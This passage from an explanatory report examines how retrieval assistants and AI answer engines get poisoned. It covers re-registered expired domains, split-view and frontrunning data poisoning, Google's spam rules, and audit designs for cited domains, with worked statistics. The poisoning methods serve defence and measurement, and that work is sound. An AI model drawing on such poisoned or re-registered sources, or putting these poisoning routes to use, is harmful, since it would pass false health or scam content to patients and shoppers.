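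What the hospital's assistant tells patients depends on when it fetches the 300 pages that a nurse approved in 2021. The salt company's page was online by 2 April 2026. If the assistant still uses the text from 2021, it would continue to warn patients about salt substitutes. If it refreshes its pages on the 15th of each month, it would pick up the company's text on 15 April. If it opens the address whenever a patient asks, it could have used the company's page on 2 April or even earlier. Many answer engines keep recent pages for a while to save time, so they work like an assistant that refreshes its pages more often than once a month.

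The refreshed index most closely matches split-view poisoning, because an old approval covers new text. The live page has no approval to misuse, but it is also unprotected. The NSA describes a similar problem with datasets crawled from the open web, where no one has checked an original version, so there is nothing to attach a hash to. A hash would also reject every legitimate update to a news site, which changes its pages many times a day.

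Advice in stored copies can go out of date, as with the handbook's snapshots, and the date of copying also matters. If the hospital built a new assistant in May 2026 from the same list of 300 addresses, it would store the salt company's text, and monthly hash checks would confirm that the text had not changed.

Carlini and colleagues also describe a second attack, frontrunning poisoning, in which someone vandalises a Wikipedia article shortly before Wikipedia makes one of its regular copies of the whole encyclopedia. Editors may repair the article within minutes, but the copy keeps the false text. The researchers estimated that an attacker could get false text into up to 6.5% of English articles if Wikipedia did nothing to stop it. They suggested holding each copy back and applying later corrections before release. Waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism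 that editors catch in time from 50% to 90%. A hospital could likewise wait before using newly copied pages, but this would help little with a re-registered domain, where the false text may stay up for years.

For a small list, the hospital can combine the designs. The assistant answers from the approved text while a separate program downloads the pages and compares their hashes. If a page has changed, the nurse sees both versions and decides which one the assistant should use. As a hypothetical example, if 30 of the 300 pages change each month and each takes five minutes to review, the nurse spends two and a half hours a month on reviews. The program can reduce this work by hashing only the main text, so that a new menu or cookie notice doesn't count as a change.

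The program should also record failed downloads. If a page returns after a long absence, as the charity's did, the program can then treat it as new and send it to the nurse with the domain's current creation date.

### Why one page can matter in retrieval

Each training example has little influence on a model that learns from millions or billions of others. Carlini and colleagues used 1,000 copies of a picture to try to change how a model labelled that picture, and the attempt still failed in four cases out of ten.

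Retrieval uses far fewer texts at a time. Suppose the hospital's program splits its 300 pages into 3,000 passages and gives the model the five that best match a question. The salt company's page supplies 10 of the 3,000 passages, or 0.33%. If a patient asks about salt substitutes and two of those ten are among the best five, the company has written 40% of the passages the model receives. For a question about dialysis appointments, its share would probably be zero.

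In a small collection, the company's page may even be the only one on its subject. On the open web it would compete with health agencies and patient groups, but the nurse may have approved just one page about potassium in 2021 because one was enough. The model only has to use the passage it is given, without learning anything from the page, and Shah and Ozgur's experiment with a single false article at the top of the search results suggests that models often do.

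However, poisoned text is easier to remove from a retrieval system than from a trained model. Once the hospital deletes the page's passages and any saved answers based on them, the assistant can no longer draw on the company's text. A model trained on poisoned data keeps what it learned until its developer trains it further or replaces it, and the research on hidden behaviours shows that further training does not always remove them.

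## Judging what Google's expired-domain rule covers

A hospital can control what its own assistant reads, but a patient who asks a public answer engine depends on search companies to notice that the salt company has taken over the charity's domain. Google's spam rule on expired domains, in place since March 2024, clearly covers casino pages on charities' old domains. The rule is harder to apply to pages that stay on the old subject, and readers are also less likely to question those pages.

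### What Google said before 2024

In *Good news about expired domains*, a post on the webmaster forum WebmasterWorld, Google representative GoogleGuy (2003) wrote that Google would reset a domain's authority when it expired, even if old links to it were still on the web. A new holder could get into Google's index but would get no credit for those links. One forum member planned to reuse a meditation domain for another meditation site and asked whether the old links would count, since they would still be relevant. GoogleGuy replied that the new holder would have to earn links from scratch. Under that policy, the salt company's page in the earlier PageRank example would drop to the minimum score.

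Expiry auctions soon made this harder to enforce. Domain Name Wire's *Domain name reassignment foils Google* (2006) reports that around 2004, Google began removing domains from its index when they were about to expire. Services such as SnapNames then started passing expired names directly to buyers, and Google's clean-up missed them.

TheDomains' *Google Doesn’t Count Existing Backlinks* (2009) reports that the Google engineer Matt Cutts told Danny Sullivan, then a search journalist, that links could reasonably carry over when one company bought another. It says Google used its systems to look for people who bought expired domains, or bought domains just for their links. The article concludes that Google would ignore the old links to most domains that were re-registered or auctioned. Google would not explain how it told the cases apart.

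A Google patent, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Updated Google Patent Hints At Linkage Penalties and Site Expiry*, describes one possible method, which compares a page's content with the text of the links to it. If they differ significantly, the domain may have a new owner, and the search engine can ignore or discount links from before the change. A casino page would fail this comparison if the links described an arts charity. The salt company's page would probably pass, because a link that reads "potassium advice for kidney patients" still describes its subject. The patent does not prove that Google uses the method.

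Patrick Stox of Ahrefs, a company that sells backlink data, described similar behaviour in a TechCrunch article that BusinessGhana reposted. He thought old links would more than likely count again if a site came back with similar content, but that Google would probably ignore them if, for example, a technology site became a food blog. He also said Google had never answered the question very clearly.

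Google's later statements were indeed more cautious than the one from 2003:

- In its December 2022 office hours, Google (2022) said that links to a missing page count again once the page returns, if its systems still consider them relevant. The question was about error pages, not new holders.
- In Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's John Mueller* (2022), from the same month, Mueller, who answers website owners' questions for Google, tells buyers not to assume that an old domain comes with ranking value.
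- In Search Engine Journal's *Google on Dealing With Sneaky Use of Expired Domains*, somebody asks Mueller directly whether Google resets the links. He doesn't say. He explains that Google has to be "super cautious", because people also revive their own old sites or pass them on, and that it does not always get this right.

Sullivan, by then Google's public liaison for search, made the same point to TechCrunch. He noted that TechCrunch itself had changed owners without changing what it did, and said it would be unfair to treat every purchased site as spam. That is a good reason not to penalise every change of ownership, but it doesn't help readers tell whether an old citation still refers to the organisation that earned it.

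### The rule and its penalties

Google announced the rule on 5 March 2024. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) defines expired domain abuse as buying an expired domain and repurposing it mainly to manipulate search rankings, with content that has little or no value to users. The current Google spam policies give three examples:

- Affiliate content, which earns the site a commission on sales, on a government agency's former site
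- Commercial medical products for sale on a non-profit medical charity's former site
- Casino content on a former elementary school site

A site that breaks the rule may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google detects violations with automated systems and sometimes human reviewers, who can impose a penalty called a manual action. The site's owner then gets a notice through Search Console, Google's service for website owners, and can ask for another review. An auditor can't see that notice, and a domain's presence in the results doesn't show that Google has checked it.

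The 2003 policy took away the benefit of old links but left the new site free to compete. GoogleGuy said that there was no penalty for using an expired domain. Since 2024, Google has been able to demote or remove the new site itself.

Google does not seem to penalise websites that still link to the domain. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: We Don't Penalize For Old Outbound Links With Shady Content*, Mueller tells the owner of a lodging website that Google won't penalise the site for linking to a business that lost its domain to someone with shady content. The hospital therefore has little reason to repair its link to the kidney charity for the sake of its own search ranking.

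### Four conditions

For a site to break the rule as Google words it, four things have to be true.

**The domain has expired.** Google doesn't define "expired". In the ordinary sense, the word covers any domain whose holder failed to renew it, including one that a registrar auctioned before deletion. It does not cover a live domain that its holder sold.

**Somebody bought and repurposed the domain.** Registering a deleted domain for the usual fee presumably counts as buying it. It is less clear whether the domain has been repurposed if the new site covers the same subject as the old one.

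Auditors can seldom prove that the main purpose of reusing an expired domain was to manipulate rankings. Google says that people don't commit expired domain abuse by accident, and that those who do it generally expect visitors to find their sites only through search engines. A shop with premises and regular customers is therefore a less likely offender than a site with only articles and advertisements, though many honest websites also depend on search.

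**The content has little or no value to users.** The definition doesn't mention accuracy, and a page that is useful overall can still contain a dangerous mistake.

Applied to five common cases, the conditions give these results:

| Case | Does the rule cover it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Casino on a school's old domain | Yes | Google uses it as an example |
| Revived news site with machine-written articles | Probably, if the domain expired | The articles add little, but the motive may be hard to prove |
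| Honest new business | No | The site exists to serve its customers |
| Plausible health page with one false claim | Unclear | Most of the page may be useful |
| Name bought at an expiry auction | Yes, if the other conditions are met | The holder failed to renew, but the old creation date can hide the sale |

### The casino and the bakery

The casino is the easiest case, but an auditor still needs to know who controls the domain. If the school still controls it and somebody hacked the website, Google's rule on hacked content applies instead. If the school rents out a page to a casino, Google's site reputation policy applies. It covers outside content that someone publishes on a site mainly to exploit its ranking. Google does not apply manual actions under this policy to results shown in the European Economic Area, though it may rank the part of the site with the outside content separately.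 The expired-domain rule has no such exception.

The case of the vegan bakery that took over a closed nursery's domain is nearly as clear. Google says it is fine to use an old domain for a new, original site that puts people first. The bakery may still have trouble ranking. Search Engine Journal's *Google Explains Expired Domains And Ranking Issues* describes a new site on an expired domain that could not rank even for its own brand name. A former holder's spam can also cause problems. In an exchange reported by Search Engine Roundtable (2013), Cutts expected any manual action from 2001 to have long since expired, but said the domain's behaviour then could have caused problems with the ranking algorithms.

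An honest new owner can at least tell readers that a domain has changed hands. Addictinginfo.org used to be a partisan American news site. Addicting Info's *History of this domain* says that the registration lapsed, that the current owner acquired the domain in 2026, and that the new site doesn't speak for the old one or use its writers' names. The new site also publishes political articles, so someone following an old link would not notice the change from the subject alone. This is the owner's account, and an auditor would still check the dates.

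### Revived news sites

The Hairpin, a women's culture blog, closed in January 2018. On the Media's early 2024 radio report *Meet the Serbian DJ Running an AI Clickbait Business* describes how the Wired journalist Kate Knibbs learned that it was back online. The site was full of generic articles, many about the meaning of dreams, and she thought they were clearly AI-written. Nebojša Vujinović, a Serbian DJ and entrepreneur, owned it.

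The Hairpin had covered many subjects, so an article about dreams would not stand out the way a casino guide would. The Frisky, another defunct women's site that Vujinović bought, stayed even closer to its old subjects, with articles about celebrities and bra sizes. An auditor who only looked for a change of subject could easily have passed both sites. The main change was in who wrote the articles and how much care they took.

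Vujinović told On the Media that he searched auction sites every day for established websites, because links from publications such as Forbes or the BBC gave them a better chance of ranking. His team mostly used ChatGPT, and he said they checked the facts. Knibbs called the revived Hairpin's writing "the worst thing you've ever read". If she was right about the quality, the site fit Google's conditions well, although Google had not yet announced the rule. Owners rarely explain their motives so openly, and the case would be weaker without that interview.

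Other revivals leave more room for doubt:

- **The Unofficial Apple Weblog.** Boing Boing's *The Unofficial Apple Weblog returns as plagiarized hyperslop* (2024) describes how a new owner revived the site after Google's rule came in. It published articles under former writers' names, with AI-generated pictures in place of their photographs. The subject and the names both looked right, so a reader would have had to contact the writers to discover the change.
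- **Cambridge Analytica.** The political data company closed in 2018. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Someone Has Brought Cambridge Analytica Back as a Zombie Slop Farm*, found its former domain carrying AI-generated articles about data and privacy, many of them plagiarised, under the name CA Privacy Watch. There was also some pop psychology. At least one of its writers did not exist.
- **Kotaku Australia.** Aftermath's *Kotaku Australia Dead Inside Do Not Enter* found a guide to hair bonnets at the former video game site. All the articles had the same byline, and the registration data named an Australian "SEO Specialist" as the holder. SEO, or search engine optimisation, is the business of improving search rankings, so the holder's job is a clue to the motive, though not proof.

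Some of the sites Vujinović bought changed subject. Apple Daily, a pro-democracy newspaper in Hong Kong, closed after the authorities froze its assets and arrested its founder. By early 2024 its English-language domain offered username ideas and birthday wishes for teachers. An auditor would notice this change of subject at once.

Google can also act against such sites without proving that the domain expired. Its rule on scaled content abuse, announced on the same day, covers large numbers of pages generated mainly to manipulate rankings, whether a person or a machine writes them. This may be the easier rule to apply to a site that publishes hundreds of machine-written articles, but a revived site with twenty might escape it.

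### A health page with one false claim

The salt company's page closely resembles Google's second example, commercial medical products sold on a medical charity's former site. A salt substitute is a food, but the company markets it as safe for kidney patients. Google would have good grounds to treat the page as abuse, even though it is still about potassium and kidney disease.

Now suppose the new holder sells nothing. The page has ten paragraphs of sound advice on diet and one sentence claiming that salt substitutes are safe for everyone with kidney disease. Most of it is useful, and there may be no sign that the holder wanted to manipulate rankings. The expired-domain rule probably doesn't cover this page, though the false sentence could do as much harm as the company's claim.

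Some of Google's other rules might apply. Copying the advice from another site without adding anything could count as scraping. If the holder passes the page off as the Northmoor Kidney Trust's, the rule on scams and fraud covers the impersonation. That rule also mentions false information about a business or service, but a false statement about potassium is about neither. An original article under the holder's real name could therefore break none of these rules. Google might still rank a health agency's page above it, but the spam policies don't require Google to remove the article.

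### Auctions and private sales

A name bought at an expiry auction is an expired domain in the ordinary sense. Whether it becomes abuse depends on what the buyer does with it, and the bakery could have bought its domain the same way. The sale is hard to notice, though Google may have better data for this than an auditor. GoogleGuy mentioned several sources going back to 2000, as well as Google's own stored copies of the web's links. But the 2006 clean-up missed auctioned names, and Google has not published a test of how many it finds today.

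The rule's wording also leaves out private sales of working websites, which is a larger gap. In *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) investigated Brown Brothers Media, which buys established online publications and fills them with thousands of AI-generated articles a month. In 2025 the company said its network had passed 50 million page views a month. One of its purchases, Space Daily, continued to cover space. In *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer*, Tangermann (2026) reports that the company made up a NASA engineer and published articles under her name.

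If the former owners sold these publications while the registrations were still active, the expired-domain rule doesn't apply, however poor the new articles are, but the scaled content rule could apply. The difference hardly matters to somebody who cited Space Daily years ago, because either way the link leads to a publisher they did not choose.

### AI answers in Google Search

In May 2026 Google changed the opening of its spam policies to mention AI. Schwartz compares the two versions in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. The old text defined spam as techniques to deceive users or manipulate Google's search systems into ranking content highly, and the new text adds attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search. *Google: Spam Policies Apply To AI Responses* (Search Engine Roundtable, 15 May 2026) quotes Google's explanation that it wanted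 to make clear that the policies apply to all of Google Search, which includes AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

Google's definition of expired domain abuse still refers only to search rankings. It does not mention, for example, reviving a charity's domain to get it cited in AI Overviews, regardless of where it ranks. The policy's new opening does cover this case, and Google reserves the right to act against any spam it detects. The policy does not mention AI products outside Google Search, such as the Gemini app.

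Applying the rule to AI answers does not guarantee that they exclude every site that breaks it. In January 2025, before the clarification, Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google could show sites with manual actions in AI Overviews. Google may have changed its systems since, but it still says in its policies only that an offending site may rank lower or may not appear.

### Other companies' answer engines

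Google's rule does not bind other companies. Microsoft runs its own index, Bing, with separate guidelines for website owners, and uses it for its Copilot assistant. An auditor should read those guidelines instead of assuming that Microsoft treats expired domains as Google does. Even if they contain no rule on expired domains, Microsoft may still discount the domains' old links, as Google did for about two decades before it published its rule. A written rule would also not prove that Microsoft enforces it.

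A rule's effect is harder to judge when an answer engine combines several indexes or changes its index supplier. Chen and Koudas found so little overlap between ChatGPT's results and Google's that a Google penalty may have little effect on ChatGPT. An organisation that buys an answer engine can ask the vendor which indexes it uses, whether it removes pages that those indexes have demoted, and whether it keeps its own copies of pages after they leave an index. If it does keep copies, a page can stay in the answers after the search company has acted against it.

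### Evidence of enforcement

The owner of The Hairpin seems to have lost much of his search traffic after the rule took effect. Originality.ai, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, says in *AI Clickbait Kingpin Gets Punished by MediaVine and Google* that Google "crushed" his sites. It also describes a Reddit post, apparently by him, complaining that his advertising company had dropped him.

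But this does not show that the expired-domain rule was responsible. On 5 March 2024 Google announced a change to its main ranking systems, a spam update and three new spam rules, although the one on site reputation took effect only in May. The expired-domain rule, the scaled-content rule or the ranking change could have hurt Vujinović's sites. Before the announcement, Knibbs had also told On the Media that some of Vujinović's largest sites were already losing traffic.

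The 2026 updates are no easier to interpret. Google released several that year, each covering all languages:

| Start | Length | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| 24 June | About two days | Southern (2026), in *Google Begins Rolling Out The June 2026 Spam Update*, calls it the second of the year |
| 18 August | A few days, as planned | Schwartz (2026), in *Google August 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out*, warns of possible collateral damage |
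| 24 September | Two weeks | Schwartz (2026), in *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Done Rolling Out*, gives 8 October as the end |

The September update took much longer than the others. *Sites breaking Google spam rules face lower rankings in two-week window* (Rijo, 2026) gives 19.5 hours to three days for the earlier ones. We can't tell from the length which kinds of spam Google was targeting. In *The August 2026 Google Spam Update* (Gabe, 2026), a search consultant examined four cases. The topics he lists include scaled content, AI-generated text, thin affiliate pages and malicious activity, but not expired domains.

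Google's own figures are too broad to show how many re-registered domains they include. Sullivan told TechCrunch that Google was keeping millions, perhaps hundreds of millions, of pages and sites out of the top results. In May 2025 Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google was using better AI to stop 20 times as many scam pages.

The revivals since 2024, like the gambling pages on 52 charity addresses, show that people still think old domains are worth reusing, but not that Google ranks those pages well. A site can stay online for years with no search traffic, and its owner may hope for visits from old links or for citations in ChatGPT. Journalists also tend to write about well-known names, so their cases aren't a fair sample. Commercial backlink tools can't show how well Google ranks these pages either, since Google says that outside "authority" scores don't correspond to any of its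 own signals.

A useful study would compare re-registered domains with similar sites whose holders had not changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers followed 500 of each through a spam update. Before the update, each group had 1,000 pages in Google's top ten for a fixed set of searches. Afterwards, the re-registered domains had 700 and the others had 900. The re-registered domains lost 30% and the others lost 10%, a difference of 20 percentage points. If the researchers had followed only the re-registered domains, they would have put the effect at 30% and overstated it by half.

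Even then, the researchers would need to match the groups by content, because the rule on scaled content could explain the extra loss if the re-registered domains had more machine-written articles. They would also need to count domains from expiry auctions separately, since Google may miss more of those. Pages that stay on the old subject would need a separate count too, since the comparison in Google's patent would tend not to flag them.

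## Testing which domains AI answer engines cite

Anyone can test an answer engine by asking it questions and looking up the domains it cites. James Brockbank, who runs the marketing agency Digitaloft, did this with ChatGPT in July 2025 and found gambling pages on several charities' former domains. His examples show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. Security and brand-protection companies have since run much larger tests, but they counted fake shops, phishing pages and invented domains. None reported a separate rate for domains that had changed owners.

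### Brockbank's examples

Brockbank asked ChatGPT to recommend casinos and bookmakers, then opened the pages it cited. Among its sources for no-deposit casinos, ChatGPT cited a list on a domain that had belonged to NVA, the arts charity. About 9,100 other domains linked to that domain, including those of the BBC, CNN and Bloomberg. The page promoted casinos outside GamStop, the British scheme that lets people with gambling problems bar themselves from gambling sites. For the best bookmakers, ChatGPT cited lists on three other domains that had belonged to a drug and alcohol charity, another charity and a British bag retailer.

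He also found casino lists on sites that he believed hackers had altered. One belonged to a California lawyer who represents domestic violence victims. Her site had reviews from recent weeks and she still had her licence, so he concluded that the domain had not expired. On an American summer camp's site, the casino page looked blank because its text was white on white.

These are selected cases. Brockbank chose gambling because he had seen so many examples there, and he doesn't report how many questions he asked or how many citations were sound. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Recommendations Potentially Influenced By Hacked Sites* describes his work as personal testing, not a comprehensive study. He also acknowledges that somebody may have built the pages "for links", to help casinos rank in ordinary search, and that ChatGPT may have cited them without being the target. The motive would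 then be different, but a reader would still get a casino recommendation from a charity's former domain.

Brockbank is confident that the domains' authority explains the citations, and he thinks recent dates helped, since every page had a date within the previous month. He inferred both explanations from pages that ChatGPT cited. To test them, he would have needed to check whether ChatGPT less often cited similar gambling lists that had older dates or were on domains with few links. Chen and Koudas later found only a small association between backlinks and ChatGPT's citations. Since 2025, ChatGPT has also started limiting many of its searches to a single website, according to Search Engine Journal, so the same questions might bring up different pages today.

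### Podqi's shopping test

Podqi, a company that sells brand protection, put questions about 151 brands to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in September 2026. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, gives examples of the questions, such as which websites are best for buying a brand and whether it ships abroad. Podqi collected 6,795 answers in two rounds, according to Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*:

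| Engine | Answers that included a risky site |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 8% |
| Gemini | 4% |
| All three | About 9% |

An answer counted as including a risky site even if it only mentioned the site or warned against it. Of these answers, 57% recommended shopping at the site, 34% included it without a warning and 9% advised against it. About 5% of all answers therefore recommended a risky site. ChatGPT warned most often, in 24% of its answers that included a risky site. Answers to questions about regional shops and international delivery included risky sites 16% of the time, and some answers named regional shops for brands that had none.

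Podqi counted three kinds of site as risky: shops that impersonate a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned domains. Neither Antipov nor Landymore gives a share for abandoned domains, so they could account for almost none of the 9% or a large part of it. Antipov describes the abandoned domains as inactive addresses that scammers could take over later, while Landymore writes of risky sites that "puppeted" dead retailers. An inactive address isn't evidence that an engine has cited a new owner's page.

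Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026) gives a higher figure, reporting that more than 18% of answers in Podqi's study drew on a "fake, infringing or invalid" website. The article does not explain how this relates to the 9% figure. "Invalid" may include broken addresses that the lower figure leaves out.

Podqi has a commercial reason to find a serious problem, and it chose both the brands and the definition of risk. This is less of a concern for the comparison between engines, because all three received the same questions. Podqi also wrote those questions, so the percentages don't measure how often real shoppers see risky sites.

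The share of answers that cited risky sites fell from 12% in the first round, in early September, to 7% in the second, later that month. The engines may have improved, or the questions may have differed.

### Invented domains and cloned shops

Netcraft, which sells services for finding and removing phishing sites, tested models without search. For *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, its researchers asked models from the GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands. The answers contained 97 different domains:

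| Domains in the answers | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Belonged to the brand | 64 | 66% |
| Unregistered, parked or without active content | 28 | 29% |
| Belonged to an unrelated business | 5 | 5% |

Netcraft's table counts each domain once, however often the model gave it, so it doesn't show that the model gave the right address two-thirds of the time, as Netcraft concludes. If the model gave a bank's correct address in nine answers and a wrong one in the tenth, the table would count one correct domain and one wrong one. The share of wrong answers could therefore be much lower than a third.

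Some of the 28 inactive domains may once have belonged to a brand that moved, and the model may have learned the address while it still worked. The model may have invented others that nobody ever registered. Archived web pages or registration records could show which are which, but Netcraft did not report checking them.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied invented domains on a larger scale in 2026. It ran 685,339 prompts about 913 brands through two small 2025 models and collected 2.1 million addresses. Security systems flagged 13,229 of them (0.6%) as malicious. The researchers wrote the prompts to provoke mistakes, so ordinary users would probably see fewer.

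Unit 42 also reports about 250,000 invented domains that nobody had registered, which is hard to reconcile with its own breakdown. About 809,000 addresses didn't resolve, but only 10.8% of these, or roughly 87,600, had a made-up domain. The rest added an invented page or subdomain to a registered domain. On those definitions, at most about 87,600 domains could be unregistered.

The team then watched for new registrations. Scammers registered one domain, which resembled that of a postal service's online marketplace, 23 days after the models first produced it. Two other domains were re-registered. One resembled the domain of a regional European bank, and the post does not identify its earlier holder. The other resembled the domain of a bank in the United Arab Emirates and had belonged to a scammer who used it to steal passwords, so it had no good reputation to pass on.

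Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, found in June 2026 that ChatGPT's shopping results linked to copies of the websites of the British retailers Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) describes web addresses that added words such as "official" or "london" to Russell & Bromley's name. According to *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites* (Shah, 2026), OpenAI confirmed that it had removed the sites Ask Silver reported.

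Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and Next, another retailer, absorbed it. The brand no longer had its own website, but people still searched for it. The situation is similar when a charity closes, except that here the scammers used new lookalike domain names.

Netcraft's second test is closer to what a user sees. For *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026), it asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the login pages of large banks and retailers. The engines gave 2,905 answers with 20,706 links, and 1.7% of the answers contained a malicious link. Netcraft does not report how many of those links led to domains that had a previous owner.

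| Test | What the company counted | Why it does not measure lapsed domains |
|---|---|---|
| Podqi | Risky shops | Published accounts give no share for abandoned domains |
| Netcraft, 2025 | Domains that the brand did not control | The models had no search, and inactive domains may never have had a holder |
| Unit 42 | Malicious addresses and unregistered domains | An invented name usually has no former holder |
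| Ask Silver | Cloned shops | The clones used lookalike names |
| Netcraft, 2026 | Malicious links | Nobody separated re-registered domains from other malicious ones |

All five tests also concern brands and shopping or login pages, so none would have counted the salt company's page about kidney disease, which doesn't ask for a password or imitate a shop.

### How to run an audit

Researchers already have large collections of citations from answer engines. *User First Intelligence* (2026) lists several audits, including one of more than 366,000 citations and another of 11,000 real queries. These audits compare types of source, popularity or signs of AI writing, and none is described as checking whether a domain had changed owners. If the researchers saved the addresses and dates, someone could add that check without running new queries, though the pages may have changed since.

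For a new audit, suppose the hospital wants to know which domains public answer engines cite on kidney disease. It could proceed as follows:

1. Write 100 questions, based on what patients ask, and fix the wording before looking at any answers.
2. Choose three engines and record the product, search mode, country, language and account settings.
3. Ask each engine every question five times, spread over several weeks. This gives 1,500 answers.
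4. Save each answer with its date, its links and a copy of every cited page.
5. Make a list of the cited domains without duplicates, and check whether each has changed hands.
6. Go back to the answers and record what each one did with the pages from those domains.

The wording of each test question needs to stay fixed because it can affect the sources an answer engine cites. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) compared two kinds of questions, those from users who wanted a claim checked and those from users who seemed to believe it. This difference had a small but statistically significant effect on the credibility of the sources. "Are salt substitutes safe with kidney disease?" and "I've read that salt substitutes are fine for kidney patients, so which should I buy?" should therefore count as separate questions.

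Wording can also affect whether an AI answer appears. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) cites a study of 55,393 trending queries in which Google showed AI Overviews for 13.7% of all queries but 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The hospital should record searches that return no AI answer, since leaving them out would make a risky source look more common than it is.

Results from one engine don't carry over to another. In an older audit that the same survey describes, Bing Chat and Perplexity cited 355 domains between them, and only 26% of these appeared in both engines' answers. A claim about "AI search" in general would need evidence from many engines.

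Repeated runs matter because the engines write new search queries for every answer, as Chen and Koudas found. Seer Interactive's *Can a prompt undo years brand building?* reports second-hand, from the analyst Kevin Indig, that only 2.3% of citations stayed the same over three runs of a prompt. This fits the experience of the reporter Stark (2026), who in *AI chatbots might direct you to ghost store scams* could not reproduce the security company Norton's example of a chatbot recommending a fake shop, but found another shop that looked suspicious through repeated tests. A single answer that doesn't show a problem is therefore weak evidence that the problem has gone away.

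Spreading the runs over several weeks helps catch larger changes in citations. Crowe (2026) reports in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers fell by up to 90% while their Google rankings held steady. An audit run entirely before or after such a change would miss it.

The domain check uses the same date comparison that auditors apply to references. However, an answer engine's citation is always new, so its date can't be used to learn about the domain's former holder. The auditor has to rely on the earliest snapshot or on older links from other sites. The comparison also flags domains bought by honest buyers, so the auditor should record separately whether the page misleads readers.

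### Did the answer use the claim?

A list of citations cannot show whether a source influenced the answer. Suppose an engine cites the salt company's page next to two health agencies. The answer could do any of the following:

| Result to record | What the answer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim used | Repeats something that only this page claims | Calls the company's product safe for kidney patients |
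| Source unclear | Repeats something that several cited pages contain | Advises patients to watch their potassium |
| Link only | Lists the page but uses nothing recognisable from it | Warns against salt substitutes and links to the page under "further reading" |
| Warning | Mentions the page and advises against relying on it | Notes that the page belongs to a company that sells the product |

The first result is the most serious because a false sentence in the answer reaches nearly everyone who reads it, while a bad link affects only the few who follow it. *User First Intelligence* cites a study in which users clicked a link inside an AI summary in only 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

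Two people should classify the answers separately, without knowing which domains have changed owners, and then discuss any disagreements. Otherwise, an auditor who already distrusts the salt company may see its influence in answers that merely mention potassium.

A hospital that runs its own assistant can test whether a company's passages influence the answers by removing them from the collection and asking the same question again several times. If the company's claim disappears from the answers, the passages probably caused it. The hospital can't remove a page from a public engine, so it has to look in the answers for wording or details that appear only on that page.

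### What 9 out of 300 means

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the 1,500 answers cite 2,400 different domains. Checking all of them would take weeks, so the hospital picks 300 at random and finds that 9 have changed owners. It therefore estimates that 3% of the cited domains have changed owners.

Another random sample of 300 might contain 6 such domains, or 13. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true share. If the hospital drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. The Wilson formula works better than the simplest one when the share is close to zero:

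(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.03, n is 300 and z is 1.96, the value for 95%. The numbers work out as follows:

- p + z²/2n = 0.03 + 0.0064 = 0.0364
- z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) = 1.96 × 0.01038 = 0.0203
- 1 + z²/n = 1.0128

The lower limit is (0.0364 − 0.0203) / 1.0128, or about 1.6%. The upper limit is (0.0364 + 0.0203) / 1.0128, or about 5.6%. Between 38 and 134 of the 2,400 domains may have changed owners.

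Quadrupling the sample roughly halves the width of the interval. With 36 expired and re-registered domains in a sample of 1,200, the estimate would still be 3%, and the interval would run from 2.2% to 4.1%. Finding none in a sample of 300 would not rule them out, since the upper limit would be about 1.3%.

The interval also accounts only for sampling error, not for changes of ownership that the auditor missed. If creation dates miss about one change in six, as the 2016 registration figures suggested, the 9 domains would be five-sixths of the real number in the sample, and the estimate would rise from 3% to 3.6%.

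### Domains, links and answers

The measured rate of bad citations depends on whether a test counts domains, links or answers. In Netcraft's 2026 test, 0.28% of all links were malicious, but 1.7% of answers contained at least one malicious link. The second figure is six times as high because the average answer had seven links, and an answer counted if even one of them was malicious.

Sampling by domain gives every domain the same weight, whether an engine cited it once or a hundred times. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of four engines, 72% to 88% of cited domains had at most two citations. The 25 most cited domains accounted for 16% to 32% of all citations, depending on the engine. A random sample of domains therefore consists mostly of sites few users will see, and could easily miss a re-registered domain that appears in dozens of answers.

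The hospital can choose the sample to match its question:

| Question | What to sample | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| How many of the cited websites have changed hands? | Domains | Each sampled domain |
| How much of the cited material comes from them? | Links | The domain behind each sampled link |
| How often does a patient get an answer that cites one? | Answers | Every domain in each sampled answer |
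| How often does such a page mislead a patient? | Answers | Every domain, and what the answer took from the page |

The last two rows matter most for patients. They take more work to test, because an answer with seven links has up to seven domains to check.

Repeated runs complicate the arithmetic. If an engine cites the salt company's page every time somebody asks about salt substitutes, five runs give five bad answers to one question. They do not provide five independent pieces of evidence about questions on kidney disease in general. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

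design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of runs per question, and r measures how similar the results for one question are, from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (identical). With five runs and an invented r of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so one engine's 500 answers would carry about as much information as single answers to 167 different questions. For a fixed number of answers, the hospital learns more about the subject as a whole from extra questions than from extra runs, but it still needs a few runs to see how much the answers to each question vary.

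The same caution applies to Podqi's test. It collected 6,795 answers, an average of 45 for each of the 151 brands, and a single brand with an active impersonator could account for many of the risky answers. A confidence interval that treated all 6,795 answers as independent would be far too narrow.

### Experiments with false claims

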